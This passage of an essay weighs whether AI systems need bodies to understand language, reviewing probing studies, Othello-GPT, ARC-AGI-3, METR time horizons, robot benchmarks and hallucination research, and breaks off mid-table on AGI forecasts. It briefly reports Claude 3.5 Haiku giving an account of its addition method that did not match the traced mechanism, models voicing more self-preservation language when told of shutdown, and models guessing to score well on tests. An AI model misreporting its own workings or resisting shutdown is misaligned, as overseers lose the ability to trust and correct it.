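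Dreyfus answered that Madeleine has more of a body than this suggests. It has an inside and an outside, other people can move it around, and she has physical and emotional feelings. She can therefore empathise with other people and share to some extent in how they deal with the world. This seems right about Madeleine, but it greatly weakens his requirement, from "a body very much like ours" to a body that feels and can be moved. Even a simple robot can be moved, so his argument now depends almost entirely on feeling, and he would have to show that feeling is necessary for learning a language.

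Collins then tested how much someone can learn from immersion in talk. By 2006 he had spent many years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. He and a physicist in the field answered the same written questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. In a similar experiment that he ran with Robert Evans, blind people answered questions as if they could see. Sighted judges mostly failed to identify them, but blind judges usually caught sighted people who were pretending to be blind. Collins attributes the difference to the fact that blind people hear sighted people talk every day, whereas few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

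The evidence so far concerns talk rather than practical skill. Collins couldn't have built a detector, and Madeleine couldn't at first pick up a bagel, although she learned to after Sacks asked her nurses to leave food slightly out of reach. The cases support the view that linguistic competence needs much less of a body than practical skill does. They give less support to the idea that reading alone is enough for linguistic competence, because both people spent years in conversation with others who could correct them. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read to Madeleine, but its training contains much less of that kind of conversation.

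### The same question for blind people, sighted people and GPT-4

Very few experiments have given the same task to a language model and to people who lack a sense. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues did so in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object serve its purpose, as with a fairy tale book or fruit candies, but would be useless or distracting on the other, such as an instruction manual or mild painkillers.

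Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects that benefit from them. Blind participants explained their answers by the purposes colours serve, such as attracting children's attention. Sighted participants also mentioned books they owned. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

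The researchers also compared the size of the difference within each pair. On this finer measure, GPT-4's answers agreed with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23), while the blind and sighted groups agreed with each other (0.51). Hauptman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour from language in partly different ways. They may be right, but 30 pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from these differences. Odd individual answers are more suggestive, such as GPT-4's estimate that tape for scrapbooking comes in a number of colours far above its own average, when people's estimates for the tape were unremarkable.

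When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answer about instruction manuals, it began "Most I've seen", a phrase it had presumably learned from people who had seen some. Testing a text-trained model doesn't show what a mind could learn in a world where nobody had senses, because people with senses wrote the model's training data.

This model may also have learned from pictures. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained exclusively on text, but OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 as a model that accepts both images and text, and even a version that takes only text as input could have been trained on images.

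### Reading information out of a network

A model's answers don't reveal what it keeps track of while producing them. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small program that they train to read one kind of information from a network's internal numbers. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents where cities are. They give it the names of many cities and record the vector h that each name produces in a certain layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant c that make

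w · h + c

as close as possible to each city's latitude. The dot means that the probe multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With invented numbers, if h for Paris were (3.0, 0.4), w were (10, −5) and c were 20, the probe would put Paris at 30 − 2 + 20, or 48 degrees north. Paris is in fact at about 49 degrees. The researchers then test the probe on cities they left out of its training.

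A large probe might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check whether the same probe also succeeds on an untrained network. Even a simple probe may find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the model's internal numbers and see whether the output changes to match.

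Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of colour in text-trained models, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They used a standard colour space that gives each shade three coordinates, L, a and b. The distance between two shades,

√((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²),

roughly matches how different they look to people. The researchers compared the arrangement of colours in this space with the arrangement of the models' vectors for colour words. The two matched better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. Søgaard, who worked on the study, later relied on this kind of similarity in his reply to the octopus argument. Beating chance is a fairly low standard, but Bender and Koller's argument seems to leave no room for even a partial match.

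### Boards and maps

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found a clearer case in a very small domain, the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any of their opponent's discs that they trap. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from about 20 million random games. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

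A probe identified whether each square was empty, black or white, with errors on fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the model was untrained. Li's team then altered the model's internal numbers so that the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the information.

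Li's probe had an extra layer, and simpler ones did badly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered why. The model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc's status changed from one turn to the next. A simple probe trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" worked very well. Othello-GPT had learned the sort of descriptions that Agre and Chapman built into Pengi by hand. However, the moves of an Othello game completely determine the state of the board, and few other situations are like that.

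In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures and other items. They then trained simple probes to recover latitudes, longitudes and dates from the models' internal activations. With the largest model, the probe explained about 90% of the variation in the locations of places around the world, but less than half within New York City. It also did worse on countries that the researchers had left out of its training, often getting their relative positions right but not their exact ones, so some of its accuracy came from the probe's training rather than from the language model.

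In their list of references, Ma and Narayanan say these representations function as "literal world models". The phrase goes too far, since a probe that recovers a city's latitude doesn't show that the model could plan a journey there. The finding is impressive as evidence of what text preserves. People surveyed coasts and timed journeys, then wrote about places in ways that reflect how far apart they are, and training on that text recovered part of the layout. A critic can fairly add that the text contains this information only because people made the journeys.

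### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

If text preserves some kinds of experience better than others, models trained on it should capture those kinds better too. Qihui Xu and colleagues reported such a pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked several models to rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with ratings that earlier researchers had collected from thousands of people. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how strongly people experience it through a sense such as smell or touch, or how much they use a body part, such as the hand or foot, to interact with it.

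The models resembled people most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on scales related to vision. Defenders of embodied cognition would expect both results, and the second suggests that adding the missing kind of data can reduce the gap.

An earlier study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), was less favourable to these objections. The researchers asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli, each described in text. The models' judgments correlated significantly with people's in every domain, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from them. Training on images didn't clearly help GPT-4 with colour in particular. The two studies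 are compatible to some extent, because Xu's team measured how closely models resemble people, while Marjieh's mainly showed that there is some resemblance. Their findings differ more on what images contribute. Neither study could settle that question by comparing commercial models, which also differ in size and training.

The scales that Xu's team used also measure how much each sense matters to people's experience of a thing, rather than ability. A model might underrate the importance of smell to people's experience of a rose and still correctly answer that roses smell sweet. It would help to compare models' ratings with those of people who lack a sense. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* makes this possible for sight, because it reports how early-blind and sighted people rated words on six kinds of sensation. If blind people's visual ratings differ from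 sighted people's in the same way as a text-trained model's do, that difference is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding, because blind people reason well about colour.

### Mechanisms that look like understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) bring together findings about how models work internally. They think understanding is largely a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding if it has an internal feature that links the many ways a thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and updates them, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding if it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a mechanism that connects them.

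A small network that Nanda and other colleagues studied illustrates the last of these. They trained it to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, except that their clock had 113 hours. The network first memorised the sums it was shown and failed on all others. After much more training, it began to get new sums right as well. The researchers found that it had come to represent each number as an angle and was combining the angles using identities such as

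cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

This method is general, so the network could do sums it hadn't been trained on. It learned the method without being given it and without having a body. However, the example is limited to arithmetic, and critics of AI have usually accepted that machines can do arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress how unlike human understanding this can be. A language model often runs several mechanisms in parallel where a person would use one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism they had traced.

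Such a patchwork generalises to sums outside the training data. Someone who found a student using one might still doubt that the student understood addition, but much of human thinking may turn out to be a patchwork too. The important question for general AI is whether the pieces keep working together when the problem changes.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have tested whether models recover the world behind their data, and they argue that predicting the next step well is weak evidence that a model has done so. In the game Connect Four, for example, a program that assumes every column is open will nearly always name a legal move, even though it keeps no record of the board.

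*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network trained on the orbits of simulated planets. The network predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to report the forces on the planets, and looked for the law that best fitted its answers. That law was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough to predict orbits but of little use for anything else.

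An earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), used models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models produced legal turns nearly every time, but they often failed a stricter test by Vafa's team, which checked that two routes to the same junction allowed exactly the same continuations to a given destination. The team also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions. It contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

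The false map did little harm on ordinary journeys, but it mattered when something unexpected happened. At about 1% of turns, the researchers forced a model trained on the shortest routes to take a different legal turn from the one it had chosen. The share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Critics of AI have long predicted this kind of failure, in which a system does well until conditions change unexpectedly.

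But the study doesn't support the usual explanation for it. Vafa's team also trained a model on random walks through the same streets, and it handled the detours far better. This model had no more of a body or reason to care about arriving than the first, but its training had included many turns that a sensible taxi driver would never take.

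## What deployed systems and robots can and cannot do

The taxi model was a small network built for one experiment, but critics of AI make much broader predictions about the systems people use. If common sense depends on a background that nobody writes down, a system trained on text should have trouble with everyday remarks. If only a being with needs can tell what matters, the system should fail in unfamiliar situations, and more often the longer it works without help. If practical skill comes from having a body, robots should lag well behind chatbots. Researchers have tested all of these predictions, and some of the results have changed within months.

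### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in which a program has to work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. Levesque named these sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in the 1970s. He tried to choose sentences that a program couldn't solve by counting which words occur together. For example, he warned against a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "fast" occurs with racing cars much more often than with school buses.

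In a 2016 competition based on this idea, the best program answered only 58% of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models given some extra training on similar problems answered about 90% of Levesque's original set correctly. Some of the sentences in that set gave the answer away through word associations, so researchers built a larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out many such clues. The best model scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people, but later models closed most of that gap.

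In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, accepted that models had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense. Their doubt was reasonable for the 2019 models, which made elementary mistakes elsewhere. However, many people had expected any system without common sense to fail the test, so either the models had some common sense or the test was weaker than it looked. In both cases, text contained more of the background than critics had supposed.

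### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a much better test of how a player handles new situations. It consists of 135 small video games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that some figures pursue goals.

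The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the machine takes a actions, the machine scores roughly (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. If the person takes 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it has learned from earlier ones.

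In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation announced that humans could solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 100% figure means at least two people on a panel of around ten beat each game. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did.

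A forum commenter, momom2, accused the designers of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores and penalises anything lower. The accusation seems too harsh, because the designers published the method and nearly all the models were making no progress. But squaring does make a weak performance look weaker, and an average person would score well below 100%.

The models soon improved. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) covers the gains up to July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) covers the September results. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on the foundation's annual results.

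| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this loss had lowered its models' scores. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in the second setup, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. This setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people,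 who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard one.

With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they could win. But Astra cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13.

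Astra's play is a serious problem for the prediction that machines will fail wherever their training gives them no ready answer. Jaeger and colleagues had argued that an algorithm can't turn a vague predicament into a definite problem. In each game, Astra had to work out the goal as well as the rules, and it invented a shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a change to the length of one mechanism. Programmers of symbolic AI used to devise such notation by hand.

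But the games are less open than ordinary life. Everything that can matter is somewhere in a grid of 4,096 cells, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A bettor who overlooks the goldenrod has no such limited set of facts to search. The designers also removed everything that depends on culture, so the test leaves out most of what the host needs to interpret a guest's remark about the cold.

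The games may also be less new to the models than they were to people, because developers can generate thousands of similar games for training even if they never see the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something similar happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, and it plans a new test for early 2027 that will require inventing new ideas.

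### Work that takes hours

A game lasts minutes, whereas much intellectual work takes days. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before an AI agent becomes unreliable. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the agent. They then fit a curve to the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, which amounts to

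p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

The agent's "50% time horizon" is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.58, so the curve falls slowly, and the agent fails at some short tasks while succeeding at some very long ones. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, though METR's tasks can't support such a precise estimate. An employer who needs reliable work without supervision should therefore give the 50% figure much less weight than it gets in headlines.

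The 50% horizon has risen quickly, from about an hour for the best model in early 2025 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The measure also favours tasks that a program can mark. In 2025 METR gave an agent 18 real jobs from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation.

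In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and co-authors tested AI agents on something closer to open-ended work. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents managed the engineering and could carry out experiments, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. This result fits Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment better than most benchmark results do, though it rests on only two cases and newer models have appeared since.

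Accumulated errors explain many of agents' failures on long work more simply than a lack of concern for the outcome, which critics could blame. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing falls to a half after 69 steps. At 99.5%, it falls to a half after 138 steps. Small improvements in reliability can therefore double the length of work an agent can manage, whether or not it cares about the result. Accumulated errors don't explain why a paper can handle its question badly even when every step works.

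Reliability also matters for shorter work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model answered 62.5% of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would mean a 91% success rate on each attempt. More likely, the model nearly always gets some questions right and often fails on others. An analyst using it would want to know in advance which questions it often fails on.

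### From a camera image to a moving arm

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old in perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and probably less difficult than it feels. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the pattern may reflect what researchers choose to study. They rarely write papers about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or too hard for both, so tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other get most of the attention.

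Moravec's explanation makes physical skill a hard engineering problem, which is a weaker claim than that machines need needs of their own to acquire it. Many engineers now attack the problem with vision-language-action models, which extend language models to movement. A typical one works like this:

1. A camera takes a picture, and a network turns patches of it into vectors.
2. The model turns an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into token vectors and processes them together with the picture.
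3. Instead of a word, it predicts tokens that stand for movements of the robot's hand.
4. Software converts these tokens into distances and angles, and the motors carry them out.
5. The camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats.

In Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), for example, each direction of movement had 256 possible tokens. If these covered a range from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, each would stand for a step of about 0.04 centimetres, and moving 2 centimetres right would be token 179. Some newer models generate a short series of smooth movements at a time. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, which teaches it what a sink looks like. They then train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control, which teaches it how to move towards a sink.

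Independent tests of such models in new surroundings have had modest results. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a model from the company Physical Intelligence on their own robot arm. The model often did something sensible with objects and rooms it had never seen, but on average it got only about 40% of the way through a task. Company figures tend to be higher. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 at sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, without stating who measured it. That rate would mean 40 mistakes in every 1,000 parts, even though a factory, unlike a household, can keep its parts and lighting much the same from day to day.

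### Laundry, dishes and touch

General language models can also control robots by writing code. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid robot with a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. A separate program kept the robot balanced. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then attempted them with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong describes the results in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

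All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Its average score, including credit for unfinished tasks, was 71. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, scored 46. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping, and whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

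This looks much like Moravec's pattern, since the models solved navigation but could not handle socks. The test was only a simulation, however, and the models had little or no training in controlling hands. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 does better than most systems designed for robots on RoboDojo, another simulated test. If independent tests confirm this, a model that learned mostly from text and pictures will have transferred a good deal of what it learned to movement.

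Some failures also come from the software around the model, as in the ARC games. The company Robocurve had one of OpenAI's Astra models try to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, and it succeeded in five of ten attempts. After engineers let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. That is still much slower than a person, who needs only a few seconds.

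Rodney Brooks, who built robots without central plans in the 1980s, thinks robots need a sense of touch to become dexterous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies that hope to teach robots by showing them videos of human hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video doesn't record what they detect. He cites an experiment in which a person lit a match in about seven seconds, but took about four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed their fingertips. He points out that speech and image recognition benefited from decades of work on recording sound and pictures for people, while nobody has a comparable way of recording touch.

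Brooks is probably right that touch matters for fluent handling, but a lack of touch can't fully explain why robots handle objects poorly. The person with numb fingers did eventually light the match. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere showed that people could thread a cable tie by remotely controlling a pair of cheap robot arms, without touch feedback from the robot's fingers. When a robot fails at a task that a person can do with the same arms and cameras, its control is inadequate as well as its sensors. And if robots need touch data, better sensors could supply it, so Brooks's argument counts much more against present methods than against machines in general.

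### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, such as a court case that never happened, and state them as confidently as true ones. Some critics attribute even this failure, which involves no movement, to a lack of embodiment. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, use Heidegger's philosophy to explain it. On this view, people understand things within a world that has a past and a future, in moods, and with concern for how things turn out. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens, in what they call a "flat" space. They argue that it has to continue every text and has nothing to stop it when a fluent continuation would be false.

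They predict that mistakes will cluster where people rely on these aspects of existence. In one example, GPT-4 was told that the flashlight was in a drawer and the batteries were on a shelf, and then placed the flashlight on the shelf. In another, somebody without an umbrella reached for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast. They also suggest that a model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who lived some 1,900 years earlier, may answer as if they had, although it gives the right dates when asked directly.

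Seven chosen examples can't show that mistakes cluster anywhere, because nobody counted the mistakes elsewhere. Several of the examples are odd continuations of a story rather than false claims. Ackermann and Emanuilov also told twelve models they would soon be shut down. Ten of the models used more language about self-preservation when a fictional history of reasoning preceded this message. This is to be expected of a system that continues the text it receives, whether or not Heidegger's ideas help explain it.

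Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered a different explanation the same year, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. It could still answer "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than not answering, and developers train models to do well on such tests.

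A different scoring rule would remove the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.6 points for answering, while one that is 50% sure can expect to lose a point and should admit that it doesn't know.

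A comparison published by OpenAI supports this account. On a set of short factual questions, the model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong, though it also got slightly fewer right, 22% against 24%. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and this didn't require giving it moods or a sense of its own mortality.

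It also undermines the claim that a transformer must always produce an answer. A transformer must produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend training that rewards models for declining to answer, which is similar to Kalai's remedy. They treat improvements from training, and from tools such as search, as "scaffolding" that hides the defect, and they accept that current models are less likely to be misled by the question about Aristotle. But if every improvement is scaffolding, no improvement can be evidence against their theory.

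Researchers could test the explanations by training copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers. If incentives explain most false statements, a higher penalty should reduce both invented birthdays and impossible dates. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, the model should still make mistakes about time and the use of objects after it stops inventing birthdays.

### A model that breaks a fragile dish

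In a separate experiment with the simulated humanoid, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven still broke it at least once. This is direct evidence that those seven could not handle the dish reliably. Whether it is also evidence about their understanding depends on what understanding "fragile" involves.

For Piantadosi and Hill, a model understands "fragile" if it connects the word with glass, falls and careful handling in roughly the way people do. Any of these models could probably do that, and dropping a dish wouldn't show otherwise, since people who know what "fragile" means drop dishes too. A functionalist who includes the outside world in a concept's role would say that the models have only part of the concept, because the word didn't change how firmly the robot gripped. Froese and Ziemke would expect the breakage to mean nothing to the model, and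 their view would be the same if it had never broken a dish. Searle would also deny that a perfect record shows understanding, but for different reasons.

So a better robot would change some of these verdicts but not others. Supporters of a theory whose verdict wouldn't change can't use the broken dish as evidence for it, since they would have reached the same verdict without it. In any case, general AI is a matter of intellectual work, so the two rejected research papers matter more than the dish.

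## What each position implies for when general AI arrives

Forecasting general AI requires judging whether a machine could do the work at all and, if so, how soon someone will build one. Most arguments about meaning and understanding concern only the first question. Some imply that general AI will never arrive, others make its date depend on progress in another field, and several have no effect on the expected date.

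### Never

Landgrebe and Smith make the simplest forecast: general AI will never arrive. In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith calls general AI "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" by a machine. Elon Musk had predicted in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, but according to the release, it never will.

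Their "never" is conditional, because they think a revolution in mathematics could remove the barriers. Landgrebe sees no sign of one, but unless they are certain that none will happen, their forecast for a given year should be close to zero rather than exactly zero.

### After robots have learned from the world

If the embodiment claim is true, general AI can't arrive before there are robots that learn by living among people. Dreyfus fits this position because he demands a body very much like ours. Denning partly fits it too. He thinks human common sense is embodied knowledge that larger language models won't acquire, but SciTechDaily also quotes him as saying that people and machines are "aliens across an uncrossable divide", which sounds closer to saying that general AI will never arrive.

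In a panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a professional society, argues for embodiment on the grounds that text leaves out the mundane knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video. An agent with a body can test its beliefs about causes, for example by pushing a cup to see whether it falls. But AAAI also says that a body is "not strictly necessary" for this, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building embodied agents that perform as well as people. On this view, the need for a body delays general AI but doesn't prevent it.

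The length of the delay is uncertain. By the age of 18, a person has been awake for about 105,000 hours. One robot running day and night would take 12 years to get that many hours of experience. If 1,000 robots pooled their recordings, they would collect as many hours in less than five days, but the experience would not be equivalent. In Merleau-Ponty's account, what people notice today depends on what they learned yesterday, and 1,000 robots on their first day would all have a beginner's experience. Simulated training could be faster still, but the AAAI report leaves open whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed" in worlds that lack the difficulties of the real one.

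### After a new architecture

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks that general AI is possible but that language models are the wrong design for it. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* that he still held this view.

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an alternative in which a network learns how the world works mainly by observing it, then uses what it has learned to plan. If a video shows a glass sliding off a table, a network that had to predict every pixel would waste computation on the position of each splinter, which nobody could foresee. LeCun's network would predict a more abstract description of the next moment, in which the glass is in pieces on the floor. It could then choose between several possible actions by comparing their predicted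 results.

He also argues that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry one byte a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through vision alone. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read.

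The comparison is weaker than it looks. Each moment of vision is much like the next, so most of those bytes are repetitive. Children born blind also receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to talk and to reason about the world. LeCun can rightly answer that they learn a great deal by touch and hearing, but then the quantity of visual data can't explain why children learn so well.

LeCun's position implies that general AI will arrive later than extrapolating from language models would suggest, but not necessarily much later. In October 2024 he wrote on social media that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. New designs can also spread quickly. GPT-3, for example, came three years after the transformer was introduced in 2017.

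*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) makes the broader claim that deep neural networks in general are poor candidates for general AI. If that is right, LeCun's proposal is a poor candidate too, because it is also a neural network. The arrival date would then depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and trends in existing systems would be of very little use in predicting it.

### Possible, but at no particular time

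A functionalist can consistently expect general AI in 2030 or in 2300. On this view, a machine with the right organisation would have everything it needs for general intelligence. But engineers have to find that organisation, and they can't tell from functionalism how long the search will take or how much computing power the result will use.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, but they expect no human-like AI in the next few decades. Lerchner denies that any computation could be conscious, yet he thinks engineers may develop highly capable general AI. A reader who knew only their views on minds and computation would probably expect the opposite forecasts.

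### When the objection leaves the date alone

Searle's argument is compatible with any forecast for general AI, because the man in his room gives perfect answers without understanding them. The same is true of Shakeri's claim that machines lack Care, if we take literally his statement that the difference is not one of capability.

People who hold such views need two dates, one for a machine that can do the work and another, perhaps "never", for a machine that understands it. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI by work alone, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A machine could meet that standard by processing insurance claims, drafting contracts and fixing software, even if it had no bodily experience, such as feeling that a classroom is too warm. Dreyfus could fairly say that this machine lacked the kind of understanding he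 described, but it would still compete with people for office jobs.

If AI met the 90% threshold and the remaining tenth were mostly jobs that depend on reading people and situations, critics could say they had been right about what is hard for machines. But general AI, in the economic sense, would still have arrived.

Alexander separately estimates how long adoption will take, because companies don't immediately use everything that technology makes possible. He gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of these jobs to AI that actually does half of them. Denning doubts general AI, but he expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence of their own that falls short of human general intelligence and can still cause people severe problems. Sharing his doubts is therefore no reason to assume that the serious effects of AI are a long way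 off.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Few people are certain of any of these positions. Somebody who is unsure can divide their confidence among them, estimate the chance of general AI by some year on each, and add up the results. All the inputs below are invented, including the year:

| View | Confidence in the view | Chance of general AI by 2035 if it is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
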